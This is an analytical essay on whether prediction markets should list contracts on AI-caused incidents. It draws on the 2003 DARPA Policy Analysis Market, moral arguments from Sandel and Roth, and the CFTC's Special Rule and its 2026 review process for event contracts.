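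The comparison with AI incidents is imperfect, because Bell's donors would share a hatred of one person, while hardly anyone wants a town to lose its water. But some people, such as a rival or a former employee with a grudge, would like to see a particular AI company fail. A contract that names a company or a hospital is therefore closer to Bell's scheme than one that covers any public service in the country.

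Bell's killer also has a huge advantage over other bettors because only the killer can choose the day. Contract A, by contrast, covers a whole year, so a saboteur competes with everyone who expects an outage anyway and has to pay 8 cents for each dollar of payout. If outages were equally likely on every day, a $1 contract on a single day would be worth about a fiftieth of a cent. A saboteur who chose the day could then make more than 4,500 times the stake, if anyone were willing to sell.

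Bell's scheme also depends on perfect anonymity. A regulated exchange has to know who its customers are, so after an attack the police could ask who had bought the contracts. Accounts on Polymarket's crypto platform don't carry names, but Dai and colleagues point out that a public blockchain records every trade, which investigators could follow. AI incidents are in one way easier to cause than Bell's assassinations, because a killer usually has to get near the victim, while somebody can interfere with an AI agent from another country, where the local police may not care.

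Bell's logic therefore applies poorly to contracts A to D on a regulated exchange, and much better to a contract with a named target and a short deadline on a venue that doesn't check identities. This is awkward for supporters, because narrow contracts also give the best hedges and the clearest warnings.

### Profiting from disasters without causing them

The incentive argument is fairly weak for contract C, because few people could cause a thousand deaths and they would hardly do it for $89,000. The moral argument still applies fully.

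The philosopher Michael Sandel has made this argument for years, using examples from the history of life insurance. *The Moral Economy of Speculation* (Sandel, 2013) describes eight hundred German refugees left without food or shelter on the edge of London in 1765. Speculators at Lloyd's, the coffeehouse where the city's insurers met, bet on how many would die within a week. The gamblers had not stranded the refugees, who presumably never heard of the bets and were no worse off for them. Both sides of each bet had agreed to it, yet most people find the bets appalling. Sandel concludes that the fault must lie in the "dehumanizing attitudes such wagers express". He argues that indifference to suffering is a sign of bad character in the gambler, and that institutions that encourage it coarsen everybody.

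Sandel doesn't condemn every bet on death. In the 1980s and 1990s, investors bought the life insurance policies of people dying of AIDS. An investor might pay a patient $50,000 for a $100,000 policy, and would earn more the sooner the patient died. Sandel finds the investor's position troubling, but he would weigh the damage to people's attitudes against the good of giving patients money for medical care. Death pools, in which players pay $15 to guess which celebrities will die that year, have no such benefit. He calls them "boutique vices", distasteful but hardly the worst problem of our time.

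By this standard, a market on AI disasters would be justified only by its warnings or its use as insurance. Sandel's 2012 book applied a similar test to the terrorism market that the Pentagon cancelled in 2003. According to SuperSummary's *What Money Can’t Buy*, a study guide to the book, he objected that such schemes "ignore the ways that markets crowd out norms". An AI engineer who now reports a danger out of duty might come to see it as a secret to trade on, and would then have a reason to stay quiet until the purchase was complete. If many engineers changed in this way, the market would reduce the flow of warnings, but nobody has tested whether they would.

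The economist Alvin Roth treats such reactions as facts that market designers have to deal with. In *Repugnance as a Constraint on Markets* (2007), he calls a transaction repugnant if some people want to take part in it and others don't want them to be able to. His examples include life insurance, prediction markets, interest on loans and the sale of kidneys. Repugnance toward lending at interest was once widespread but has mostly faded, while slavery was once an open trade and is now abhorrent. Disgust at bets on AI disasters might also fade, or it might turn out to be justified, as disgust at slavery is.

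Roth also observes that some things people accept as gifts become repugnant once money changes hands. This may explain why hardly anyone seems to mind that Manifold users bet play money on whether AI will cause a thousand deaths. The question and the deaths would be the same on Kalshi, but the winners would receive real money.

The closest recent example is the Los Angeles wildfires of January 2025, which killed 31 people directly and at least 409 indirectly. Pietruska reports in *Catastrophe markets* that people bet more than $1.2 million on Polymarket on questions such as how far the fires would spread and when firefighters would contain them. One trader signed off with "That was fun. Thanks everyone. Until the next time!" *The Ethics of Prediction Markets and Wildfires*, from the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, quotes the center's director of leadership ethics, Ann Skeet, as saying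 that gambling on others' deaths means "diminishing the value that you're placing on human life".

Pietruska's main complaint is that these markets turn a shared danger into a private one. A bettor's screen shows the number and value of their shares, and the people in the fire's path appear only as a condition for payment. Yes-or-no contracts also treat a disaster as an isolated event, although its causes usually go back years. The same could happen with AI. Traders in contract A would care a lot about whether an outage lasted 23 hours or 25, but would have no particular reason to ask why a water company had let an agent run its pumps.

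Defenders reply that plenty of respectable people make a living from death and disaster. Sandel considers this in a passage reproduced in the blog post *What Money Can't (Shouldn't) Buy* (2018), where he describes a man in Detroit who earned $14 for each corpse he took to the morgue and admitted to hoping for work. Sandel thinks that paying people per corpse dulls their sensibilities, but that the collector differs from the AIDS investors because he doesn't need any particular person to die. Contract C is like the collector's job because it doesn't depend on which thousand people die, while a contract on one hospital is more like the AIDS policies.

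The defenders' comparison with insurers does not excuse people who buy contract C, because insurers are in the position of someone who *sells* it. A life insurer makes more money the longer its customers live, so in Sandel's words it is "betting for me, not against me". Reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, also lose money when disaster strikes. Investors in catastrophe bonds are in the same position, since they lend money that they forfeit if, say, a big enough hurricane hits. Pietruska cites returns of 20% on these bonds in 2023 and 18% in 2024, but investors earned them because the disasters they had bet against did not happen.

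A better comparison is with annuities, which pay a customer a regular income for life. Roth points out that the companies selling them profit from early deaths, and few people want to ban them. The customer gets a secure income, which seems to make the company's interest in an early death acceptable. Some buyers of disaster contracts are similarly hard to condemn. Pietruska imagines an uninsured homeowner who has lost everything in a fire and bets against its containment to recover some of the loss.

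Britain banned life insurance in 1774 for buyers who had nothing to lose from the insured person's death, and AI contracts could similarly exclude buyers who have nothing to lose from the disaster. But that would exclude an engineer who knows that an agent is dangerous and has no losses to cover, and the argument that these markets would give early warnings depends on letting that engineer trade.

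Defenders can also say that a bet doesn't reveal what the bettor wants. One Polymarket user with money on the fires wrote, "I hope I do lose." Somebody might buy contract C out of fear, or to draw attention to a danger that others ignore. This is true of some traders, and it weakens Sandel's claim about character. It weakens his claim about institutions less, because an exchange that advertises bets on mass death encourages cheerful gamblers as much as worried ones.

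Polymarket's founder, Shayne Coplan, defended the fire markets partly by saying that the company had chosen the most informative ones. If people used the prices to save lives, the bets might pass Sandel's test, as life insurance does. However, the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics reports that the US Forest Service does not use these markets for forecasting and will not rely on any system that treats wildfire as something to speculate on. If the people who could prevent an AI disaster took the same position, contract C would be little more than a death pool with larger payouts.

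## The Pentagon's terrorism market of 2003

DARPA, the agency that funds high-risk research for the Pentagon, once paid for a market on war and political unrest called the Policy Analysis Market (PAM). In July 2003, days before PAM was due to register its first traders, two senators told the press that the Pentagon was about to open a betting parlour on terrorism. The Pentagon cancelled the project the next morning. The nickname "terrorism futures" stuck, although most of the planned contracts had nothing to do with terrorism.

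### What DARPA paid for

Hanson, who worked on PAM, recounts its history in *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive*. In 2000 Michael Foster, who ran quantum computing research at the National Science Foundation, persuaded DARPA to try prediction markets. By December 2001 two small firms had won grants under the programme, which DARPA named FutureMAP ("Futures Markets Applied to Prediction"). Neoteric Technologies worked with professors at the University of Iowa and had not settled on its topics when the programme ended. Net Exchange, a San Diego company, brought in Hanson and a colleague from George Mason University, and later the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research firm that would judge the outcomes. Net Exchange's project became PAM.

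This was very little money by Pentagon standards. DARPA planned to give each firm $100,000 for six months and then give one of them $750,000 over two years, though it ended up keeping both. Wyden and Dorgan (2003), in *Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan Hold News Conference*, put the spending on PAM at $600,000, with about $150,000 still to come.

DARPA's *Report to Congress regarding the Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003) justified FutureMAP much as people now justify markets on AI incidents. Prices can react quickly to something that only a few traders know, so they might give early warning. The report also described markets in which 15 to 20 invited participants would estimate the chance of particular failures in the national infrastructure. These would have been much like contract A, on an AI agent that shuts down a public service, except that outsiders could not have traded.

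DARPA's *FutureMap* web page listed open issues, including how to make the markets withstand manipulation and how to pay traders in a way that was "ethically and legally satisfactory to all sectors involved". The page's "Planned Accomplishments" section contained only "TBD".

### What people would have bet on

Polk, Hanson and colleagues described the contracts in *The Policy Analysis Market* in June 2003, a month before the row. Traders could bet on five things about each country: its economy, its civil stability, the disposition of its armed forces, US economic involvement and US military involvement. Looney (2004), *DARPA's Policy Analysis Market for Intelligence*, lists eight countries, which makes forty contracts per quarter: Egypt, Iran, Iraq, Israel, Jordan, Saudi Arabia, Syria and Turkey. Another five contracts covered US share prices, US economic output, world trade, deaths from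 terrorism and US military deaths, so two of the forty-five depended on a death toll.

The team also planned "special event" contracts on yes-or-no questions about the near future. Traders would propose them, and PAM's staff would approve or reject them. Looney's example is whether the United States would recognise Palestine in early 2005. He says a more typical bet would have been on whether the Egyptian currency would lose a fifth of its value by the end of the year.

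The ambitious part of PAM was letting people bet on combinations of events. Looney reproduces an example with invented prices from PAM's website, about whether Jordan's monarchy would be overthrown and whether the Iraqi regime would last more than a month once a war began.

| | Iraqi regime lasts over a month | Iraqi regime falls sooner | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jordan's monarchy falls | $0.30 | $0.05 | $0.35 |
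| Jordan's monarchy survives | $0.20 | $0.45 | $0.65 |
| Total | $0.50 | $0.50 | $1.00 |

At these prices, the chance that the monarchy falls is 35% overall. It is 60% (0.30 / 0.50) if the Iraqi regime lasts and 10% (0.05 / 0.50) if the regime falls quickly. A specialist on Jordan might think 60% is too low without having an opinion about the war. PAM would have let the specialist buy a conditional contract for 60 cents. It pays $1 if the regime lasts and the monarchy falls, pays nothing if both last, and returns the 60 cents if the regime falls quickly. The specialist can create this contract by spending 30 cents on one contract for "regime lasts, monarchy falls" and another 30 cents on six-tenths of a contract for "regime falls quickly".

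Conditional prices could also have helped with decisions. Hanson wanted traders to forecast how pulling US troops out of Saudi Arabia would affect stability there, then stability in neighbouring countries, and then the price of oil.

It was hard to find enough traders for so many combinations. In an early trial, a dozen students trading for real money made only about a dozen trades in a few days, which Hanson calls a serious failure. The team then switched to an automated market maker, like the one Alice and Bob traded against, so that traders wouldn't have to wait for someone to take the other side of their bet. In laboratory tests, six traders set 255 separate prices in five minutes, enough to cover every combination of answers to eight yes-or-no questions. The market maker gave the most accurate prices of the methods tested.

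According to Hanson, the team budgeted $50,000 for the market maker's losses to people who forecast well, and limited each bet to a few tens of dollars to make the money last. Looney gives the limit as $100. Looney expected the market to launch with 1,000 traders on 1 October and reach at least 10,000 by January, but Hanson says that doubts about funding had reduced the plan to a hundred testers in September, each with $100 from the project, before the public could join in January. Polk and colleagues expected a thin market even with 10,000 traders.

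### 28 and 29 July

DARPA ran FutureMAP from its Information Awareness Office, headed by John Poindexter, a retired admiral known for his part in the Iran-Contra scandal of the 1980s. The office also ran Total Information Awareness, a plan to search databases of personal information for signs of terrorism. Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator from Oregon, had been fighting that plan for months. The Senate had voted to cut off the office's funding but the House had not, so the two chambers were about to negotiate.

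On Monday 28 July, Wyden and Byron Dorgan, a Democrat from North Dakota, held a press conference where they showed a sample screen from PAM's website with the entries "King Jordan overthrown", "North Korea missile attack", "U.S. recognizes Palestine" and "Arafat assassinated". Hanson says Charles Polk, the president of Net Exchange, had added some of these to the screen's faint background as colourful examples.

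The senators' letter to Poindexter, quoted in Scoop's *DARPA's FutureMAP*, also used an example from DARPA's own report to Congress, the question of whether terrorists would attack Israel with bioweapons in the next year. The example had been public since May. EFF (2003), a digital rights group, repeated it in a summary of the report on 23 May, two months before the controversy.

Dorgan called the market "unbelievably stupid" and asked reporters to imagine another government taking bets on the assassination of an American politician. He pointed out that Jordan was an ally, and that its king would now learn the Pentagon was planning to take bets on his overthrow. Wyden objected that terrorists could bet on attacks they were planning and use the winnings to pay for more, or place bets to mislead the authorities, and that DARPA would not know who they were. He said anyone with inside knowledge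 of an attack should call the FBI instead of buying contracts.

Both senators admitted that they did not know all the details. Wyden said they were relying only on the website, but that he had written to ask about the research, including this project, and never got an answer.

Wyden and Dorgan (2003) said in *U.S. Senator Ron Wyden Holds News Conference Following Closed Policy Luncheon* that the Pentagon took the page down a couple of hours after they spoke and dropped the project the next morning. Hardly anyone in Washington defended it. The Washington Times (2003) reported that Bill Frist, the Republican leader of the Senate, had also written to two committee chairmen about the funding. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, told members of Congress that "maybe they got too imaginative in this case" (AFP, *Pentagon terminates scheme for online betting on future terrorist attacks*,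 2003).

Hanson complains that in the day between the accusation and the cancellation, nobody from Congress asked the team whether the accusations were true or whether it could drop the offending parts. He says DARPA said nothing. By 1 August the Los Angeles Times (2003) was reporting that Poindexter would probably resign. According to Route Fifty's *In his resignation, Poindexter defends projects* (2003), he did so in a five-page letter, in which he blamed the political climate and ignorance about his programmes. He left on 29 August, and all of the office's research ended soon afterwards.

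### Which accusations were true

Hanson denies that the team planned to let people bet on individual terrorist attacks. He is right about the regular contracts, but the team had left room for contracts on special events and had used an assassination as an example when advertising the market.

| Accusation | What the plans show |
| --- | --- |
| People could bet on Arafat's assassination or the fall of Jordan's king | Neither was among the regular contracts. Both were on the sample screen, and traders could have proposed them as special events. |
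| People could bet on a bioweapons attack on Israel | DARPA used this example to explain FutureMAP. It was not among PAM's regular contracts. |
| People could bet on how many US soldiers would die | True. This was one of the five global contracts. |
| Terrorists could finance attacks with their winnings | Hardly, because of the limit on stakes. |
| DARPA would not know who was trading | True, but the bank that held the traders' money would have known. |
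| The scheme would cost $8 million | This was the request for all of FutureMAP over two years. |

Suppose PAM's staff had approved a contract on an assassination and a terrorist had bought $100 of it, starting at a price of 2 cents. The terrorist would have made less than $4,900 from the killing, because the market maker would have raised the price during the purchase. A group with many accounts could have made more, but it would have had to give its members' details to a bank.

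Wyden's worry about false bets is harder to dismiss. If no one can stake more than $100, a few people acting together can distort a price cheaply, and an honest trader who notices can bet only $100 against them. The team ran laboratory experiments on manipulation from the start.

The accusation about soldiers' deaths was correct, and Dorgan emphasized it on 29 July. American troops were dying in Iraq almost daily, and he called the idea of making money from their deaths obscene. Under Sandel's test from the wildfire case, the bets might have been defensible if the price had helped to keep soldiers alive. The project ended before anyone asked the team to make that case.

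### Later verdicts

The newspapers were scathing at first. *Press Coverage of the Policy Analysis Market* lists headlines from 30 July including "Harebrained Defense mission aborted in the nick of time" and "Pentagon battiness". A day later, the economist Hal Varian published a column headed "A Good Idea With Bad Press".

Hanson thought this change might reflect better information, and tested the idea in a working paper, *The Informed Press Favored the Policy Analysis Market* (2005). According to Bet On It's *Terrorism Betting Markets*, independent raters scored how favourable an impression each of 396 articles gave of PAM. Hanson then compared the scores with six signs that an article was well informed. The abstract, quoted in the blog post *terrorism futures*, lists them as mentioning someone with firsthand knowledge, the time since the controversy began, the article's length, whether it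 was news rather than opinion, and the publication's prestige and frequency. Articles that were better informed by these measures tended to be more favourable to PAM.

Hanson was judging coverage of his own project, and some of the measures favour it. The people with firsthand knowledge were mostly those who had built PAM, so an article that quoted them would count as informed and probably also be more favourable. Later articles may have been more favourable because the critics had won and moved on. The study is decent evidence that the first reports were hasty, but it doesn't show whether the market would have worked, because even the best-informed journalist in 2003 didn't know that.

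Looney, a professor at the Naval Postgraduate School, thought that the critics had unfairly concentrated on attacks and assassinations. He argued that plenty of people know things about growth rates or royal successions in the Middle East that the US government does not, and that a market could have collected that knowledge cheaply. But he also thought that DARPA had relied too much on the theory of efficient markets, which holds that prices quickly absorb all available information. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, investors drove down the share price of Morton Thiokol, the maker of the faulty part, months before the official inquiry identified the company. After the Columbia disaster in 2003, they drove down the share price of Thiokol's new owner by almost exactly as much, apparently because they remembered Challenger, while investigators were looking at foam on fuel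 tanks that Lockheed Martin had made.

Looney concluded that PAM would have worked best on general background questions and worst on the threats that mattered most to national security. For those threats, he suggested a market limited to government analysts and perhaps a few outsiders.

In *The Pentagon's Ill-Conceived Market*, a letter to the Washington Post, Dorgan (2003) defended the cancellation. Besides the moral objection, he argued that markets are often wrong, citing dot-com and Enron shares, and that no responsible official would make life-and-death decisions based on a price. The Enron example is weaker than he thought, because a forecast can often be wrong and still beat the alternatives, and the CIA's analysts are sometimes wrong too. His point about officials is stronger, because even accurate PAM prices would have been useless if nobody would have acted on them.

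The economist Joseph Stiglitz was just as hostile, calling the plan a new level of absurdity in the Bush administration's faith in free markets (Stiglitz, 2003, *Terrorism*). According to Looney, he also objected that only a wealthy elite could have used the contracts to hedge against attacks. But with a limit of $100, nobody could have hedged much.

### What carries over to AI incidents

Nobody bought a PAM contract, so we can't learn from the episode whether people would have caused harm to win, the problem that Hanson's later design proposals try to solve, or whether the prices would have been accurate outside a laboratory. It did test what politicians would tolerate, but Wyden and Dorgan objected to the government sponsor, the use of taxpayers' money and Poindexter as well as to the bets, and it is hard to separate these objections. Only the objection to the bets would apply if a private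 exchange listed contract A. Still, Congress named terrorism in its 2010 law on event contracts, years after Poindexter had left, so the distaste was not just about him.

PAM's best defence was that most of its contracts were harmless. That defence doesn't cover contracts A to D, which all pay out on harm or on an official finding of it. Looney could dismiss several objections because PAM was unlikely to offer contracts on attacks, but those objections do apply to markets on AI harms. One is that a rising price would lead people to prevent the event, so traders who foresee this would never push the price high enough to give a proper warning. Another is that the public would not let anyone collect. Congress would be unlikely to let a trader be paid millions for contract C after a thousand deaths.

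A market on AI accidents would also have different insiders. PAM was meant to attract people who knew a lot about Jordan, for example, and very few of them could have overthrown its king. The contracts on US military involvement were an exception, since Pentagon officials would have known the plans and helped to make them. With AI agents, the people who know most are often those who run them, repair them or investigate them after something goes wrong, so people with inside knowledge would much more often have control over the outcome.

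DARPA also intended PAM's prices for intelligence agencies, and was prepared to lose $50,000 to good forecasters in the hope that the agencies would use them. A commercial exchange, by contrast, earns its fees whether or not anyone at a water company looks at contract A. Conditional contracts might make the prices more useful to such a company. If the prices implied a 20% chance of an outage for companies that give their agents live internet access and 5% for those that don't, managers would have some idea of what to change. They would still have to work out whether the access causes the outages or whether careless companies are more likely to allow it.

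A $100 limit like PAM's would be low enough to stop the repair engineer in the earlier example. The engineer could buy only 1,250 contracts at 8 cents and would gain about $560 from the delay, less than the expected loss of $1,000. But the limit would also halve the OpenAI employee's expected profit from the Medicare breach, to $350. DARPA's closed markets on infrastructure failures might have shown whether experts will reveal what they know for so little, but those markets ended with the rest of FutureMAP.

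## Why regulators ban some contracts, and where AI contracts fall

People who want regulators to judge each contract by its terms point out that small changes in wording can change who profits and whether those people can influence the outcome. PAM's critics in Congress gave such distinctions little weight, but US law on event contracts now largely takes this case-by-case approach. The CFTC can block a contract that pays out on crime, terrorism or war, but it has to explain why that contract is against the public interest. Earlier laws drew fewer distinctions between contracts, and some of the reasons for those laws also apply to AI.

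### Lives, onions and films

The British Parliament passed the Life Assurance Act in 1774, nine years after the bets on the German refugees, to stop what the preamble calls "a mischievous kind of gaming". Under the Act, nobody may insure a life, or most other events, without a stake in it, which lawyers call an insurable interest, and the insurer may not pay more than that interest is worth. A merchant who has lent a customer £500 can insure the customer's life for £500, so the payout only replaces money that the customer can no longer repay. A stranger can't insure the customer's life.

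If the same principle applied to contract B, on criminals using AI to shut down a hospital network, a hospital that would lose $2 million could buy at most $2 million of cover, and the gang planning the attack could buy none. This would remove most of the moral hazard, but it would also exclude informed employees. Under a 2010 American statute, however, swaps, a legal category that covers many event contracts, do not count as insurance, and states may not regulate them as insurance. An exchange therefore does not have to check whether a buyer of contract B owns a hospital.

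The US Congress banned onion futures in 1958 because two traders had manipulated the market. In 1955 Vincent Kosuga and Sam Siegel bought nearly all the onions in Chicago. They then bet that the price would fall and dumped their stock, until a 50-pound bag sold for less than the empty bag had cost. Many farmers were ruined. Kosuga and Siegel did the damage by buying and selling onions, which is normally innocent. An engineer who holds contract A, on an accidental outage, could similarly do damage through an ordinary act, by taking a long time over the repair.

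Onions and box-office takings are the only two things that US law excludes from its definition of a commodity, as the CFTC explains in its June draft. In June 2010 the agency approved contracts on how much the film *Takers* would earn in its opening weekend. The exchange, Media Derivatives, had rules for insiders. Traders with large positions who also controlled a film's marketing budget, release date or number of screens had to tell the exchange about those decisions, and studio employees who compiled the takings could not trade. The studios had raised concerns despite these rules, and a month after the approval Congress banned the contracts, before anyone had traded one.

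This precedent is discouraging for people who hope that safeguards would make a market on AI accidents acceptable, though it may only reflect effective lobbying by Hollywood. American regulators also don't object to contracts just because they involve disasters. In 1992 the CFTC approved futures on catastrophe insurance. These let insurers hedge against losses from events such as hurricanes, which no trader can cause.

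### The Special Rule

Congress's 2010 financial reform law includes a provision, known as the Special Rule, that lets the CFTC block an event contract if it is contrary to the public interest and involves unlawful activity, terrorism, assassination, war, gaming, or a similar activity that the agency has added by regulation. Lawyers call these the enumerated activities. Senator Blanche Lincoln, who wrote the provision, told the Senate that the rule should prevent markets that would "allow citizens to profit from devastating events".

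Lincoln also wanted to prevent gambling, and gave the Super Bowl as an example of an event that people would bet on for no commercial reason. In April 2026, long after leaving the Senate, she wrote to the CFTC that the Super Bowl has "strong commercial value" because it affects advertising, clothing sales and hotels. She still thought the agency should prohibit contracts on military operations, specific acts of terrorism and the assassination of named people.

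The five activities that Congress listed are all things people do on purpose, so the list leaves out accidents, even devastating ones. This greatly affects how the law treats AI contracts. The CFTC could try to add serious accidents, but it would have to argue that they are "similar" to crime or war, which seems hard to justify. As of June 2026, it had never added an activity to the list.

Under the Special Rule, the CFTC "may determine" that a contract is contrary to the public interest. The agency implemented this in 2011 with Rule 40.11, which is worded much more strictly. Exchanges "shall not" list any contract that "involves, relates to, or references" terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or unlawful activity. Read literally, this bans every such contract, whatever its benefits. The agency has since maintained that it always meant to judge contracts case by case, because Congress gave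 it no power to do otherwise.

It has used the Special Rule to block contracts only twice, and both times the subject was elections. In 2012 the exchange Nadex wanted to list contracts on who would win the presidency and control Congress. The CFTC reasoned that betting on an election is gambling, so that the contracts involved gaming. It used the same argument against Kalshi's election contracts in 2023, and added that many states forbid betting on elections. (A third exchange, ErisX, withdrew its football contracts in 2021, a day before the agency's deadline for a ruling.)

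Kalshi sued, and in September 2024 Judge Jia Cobb ruled that the CFTC had misread the word "involve". She held that it refers to "the event being offered and traded", and that an election is neither a game nor a crime. The CFTC dropped its appeal in May 2025 and now agrees with her reading. Under its old reasoning, it could have called a bet on almost anything gaming, including a bet on an AI accident.

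While that case was in court, the CFTC tried to settle the matter by regulation. As Gayed recounts, it proposed in May 2024 to declare every contract on an enumerated activity contrary to the public interest. A new chairman, Michael Selig, withdrew the proposal in February 2026 and replaced it in June with a draft that would require the agency to judge each contract, or group of similar contracts, separately.

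In 2000, the burden of proof moved from exchanges to the CFTC. From 1974 until then, an exchange had to show in advance that a new contract would not be contrary to the public interest, including that it had an economic purpose such as hedging. The CFTC found this test hard to apply, and never blocked a contract for lack of an economic purpose. Since 2000, an exchange can certify its own contract and open trading on the next business day, so the agency has to make the case against it. This may well decide whether markets on AI incidents are allowed, because there is so little evidence about their effects that either side would find it hard to prove its case.

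### The rule of December 4, 2026

The final rule keeps the approach of the June draft. The CFTC first decides whether a contract involves an enumerated activity, then whether it is contrary to the public interest (EconoTimes, *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts*, 2026).

A contract involves an activity only if an event within that activity determines how the contract settles. A connection to the subject is not enough. The CFTC illustrated this test in June with pairs of example contracts, one that meets the test and one that doesn't.

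| Contract pays if... | Within the Special Rule? | What settles it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A person commits a murder | Yes | The crime |
| A court convicts Bernard Madoff of securities fraud by a set date | No | The court's judgment, which is lawful |
| Iran starts an armed conflict in the Strait of Hormuz | Yes | An act of war |
| A given volume of crude oil passes through the Strait of Hormuz | No | A measurement of shipping, even though a war would affect it |
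| Islamic State kills more than ten civilians in an attack in Baghdad | Yes | An act of terrorism |
| US airports introduce stricter security screening | No | A decision by a government agency |

The example closest to AI is a cyberattack that shuts down electricity transmission in New York for more than 24 hours. If the US cybersecurity agency attributes it to a foreign state or a politically motivated group, the CFTC would treat the contract as involving terrorism. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the June draft, which generally limits terrorism to events outside the US on the grounds that attacks inside it are unlawful anyway.

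Gayed and EconoTimes report that the final rule keeps the settlement test, but neither repeats the examples. It is therefore safer to treat the examples as evidence of the agency's thinking than as part of the rule.

If a contract involves an enumerated activity, the agency weighs its usefulness for hedging and price discovery against the risks of settlement disputes or errors, manipulation, and traders misusing confidential information. It also considers whether the exchange can police the contract. In June the agency described contracts on terrorism, assassination and war as highly likely to be contrary to the public interest, according to FindKnowDo's *CFTC Proposes Public Interest Standard for Prediction-Market Event Contracts*. Under the final rule, it expects contracts that settle directly on one of these to fail this review in "the overwhelming majority of cases". EconoTimes reports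 no such expectation for ordinary crime.

The agency has to begin its review within 10 days of the listing. By day 15 of the review, it must send the exchange its concerns in writing, and the exchange has until day 30 to answer, perhaps by offering to change the contract. Staff can make a recommendation by day 60, the exchange can respond by day 70, and the agency can issue an order by day 90. If it doesn't, trading may continue. The review can be extended only if the exchange asks for or agrees to more time.

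Trading may also continue during the review, because under the June draft the CFTC can ask the exchange to suspend a contract but can't compel it to. The CFTC admitted that people may trade contracts it later finds contrary to the public interest, and called this an inevitable result of how Congress wrote the law. If the agency blocks a contract, the exchange has to close out everyone's positions.

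Suppose an exchange lists a version of contract B that covers attacks in a single month. The agency could take 10 days to begin a review and another 90 to finish it. The contract would have settled more than two months before the review ended, and any attacker who had bought it would have been paid. The June draft does allow one order to cover a whole group of similar contracts, which would stop the exchange from listing a new one every month, but the order would come too late to stop the first.

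### Applying the rule to contracts A to D

The CFTC has never ruled on a contract about harm caused by AI, so the answers in this table are an interpretation and could be wrong.

| Contract | Within the Special Rule? | Likely result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A: AI agent accidentally shuts down a public service for over 24 hours | Probably not, since an accident is not a listed activity | No public-interest review |
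| B: criminals use AI to shut down a US hospital network | Yes, since the attack is a crime | Probably blocked |
| C: AI plays a main part in 1,000 deaths | Probably, since terrorism or war could settle it | Probably blocked, but less certain |
| D: a government body publishes a finding that AI caused a serious breach | Probably not, since an official act settles it | No public-interest review |

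Contract A falls outside the list of activities because it pays only if nobody intended the outage. The same condition prevents criminals who cause an outage from collecting, unless they hide their intent. The contract might still be covered, because the list includes activity that is unlawful under *any* federal or state law, and an accident can happen during unlawful activity. If a state prohibited companies from letting AI agents run water systems without supervision, some of the outages that could settle contract A would result from breaking that law. In June the CFTC proposed that where states disagree about whether an activity is legal, it would be more likely to treat the activity as unlawful if the contract also did poorly on the public-interest factors. But the exchange could reply that the outage settles contract A whether or not anyone broke a law, just as the volume of oil settles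 the Hormuz contract whether or not there is a war.

If the exchange dropped the word "unintentionally", any outage caused by an AI agent would count. Terrorists or criminals could then cause the outage that settles the contract, so the agency would have good reason to review it. Without such reviews, exchanges could avoid the Special Rule by describing an attack in neutral words. To start a review under the June draft, the agency needs only "a basis to believe" that a contract involves an enumerated activity and grounds to think that it may be contrary to the public interest. The broader contract would be more useful to a water company, which loses the same amount of money whatever causes the outage, but the narrower one is easier to list.

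Contract B does badly on nearly every factor. It is a poor hedge for any one hospital, and criminals can fake the chat logs that settle it. They can also cause the event themselves, and staff at the AI company may learn of their plans before anyone else. The exchange's best argument is that the price might still provide a warning, but the warning would have to be a good one to outweigh these problems.

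The treatment of a contract on an attack depends too much on the attacker's motive. A gang that shuts down a hospital network for ransom commits a crime, so the agency has to weigh the contract in the ordinary way. A group that does the same to protest a war commits terrorism by the reasoning in the New York example, and a contract on that would almost certainly fail. An exchange that wanted to list contract B would therefore be wise to limit it to attacks for financial gain. But an extra payout is more likely to persuade people who attack for money than people who attack for political reasons, most of whom would do it anyway, so the stricter treatment falls on the contract that is less likely to induce an attack.

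Contract C is harder to classify because an accident, a terrorist attack or a war could each cause the thousand deaths. The exchange would probably cite the Hormuz example and argue that contract C is merely a count of deaths. The Islamic State example is closer, however, because it also depends on a number of deaths. Deaths in an attack are part of the attack, whereas a war only affects oil shipments. So the agency would probably review contract C, but the contract might not be expected to fail that review, because it doesn't settle *directly* on terrorism or war. The exchange could make this clearer by excluding deliberate killing. The Special Rule may then not apply at all, even though the contract would still cover AI accidents that kill a thousand people. Lincoln probably didn't intend this when she spoke of devastating events.

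Contract D looks like the Madoff and airport examples, in which a lawful official act settles the contract. The CFTC thought contracts on fraud trials could be useful, because victims and creditors need to know when they might get their money back. Companies that share a supplier with the victim of a breach might find contract D useful for a similar reason.

But Madoff's fraud was over by the time the case came to court, so nobody could have committed it to make a conviction more likely. Contract D doesn't name a particular breach, so someone could buy it, use an AI system to break in somewhere, report the breach anonymously, and profit from the crime when the government's report settled the contract. A safer version would name a breach that had already happened, such as the one at the Medicare portal, and pay out based on what investigators concluded. That contract would match the examples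 much better, though it would come too late to warn anyone of the breach.

### The ban on easily manipulated contracts

A contract that the Special Rule doesn't block must still be "not readily susceptible to manipulation", like every contract on a registered exchange. The exchange must also monitor trading and prevent interference with the settlement. The CFTC seems to consider this duty important. Katten's *Game Plan or Game Changer*, a law firm's guide to the June draft, mentions an earlier advisory on it.

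This is the only serious check for contract A, and it is hard for the contract to pass. The company that runs the service also keeps the log of when the service came back. An exchange could solve this by hiring an independent firm to test the service every few minutes, much as the film contracts relied on an outside company for takings data. The slow engineer is a bigger problem. The exchange could ban employees of public services from trading, but it would have trouble stopping their relatives. A disclosure rule like the film exchange's, which applied to large positions, could also miss the engineer, who needs only a small one.

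Contract C does best on this test, because hardly anyone can "readily" cause a thousand deaths. Its weak point is the ruling on whether AI played a main part, though an independent panel might handle that well enough. The obvious danger with contract D is the officials who choose the publication date. Federal law already bars federal employees from trading derivatives for personal gain on non-public information from their jobs, but that provision doesn't cover employees of the AI company under investigation. Contract B would struggle on this test for much the same reasons as under the Special Rule.

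For the category of event that Rule 40.11 originally covered, the statute also requires the outcome to be "beyond the control of the parties" to the contract. That is easy to check when two banks make a private deal about the weather. It is harder on an exchange with a million anonymous-looking accounts, where an outcome that no trader controls on Monday could be within one trader's control on Tuesday. Congress seems to have assumed that holders of event contracts can't influence the event, which opponents of these markets doubt.

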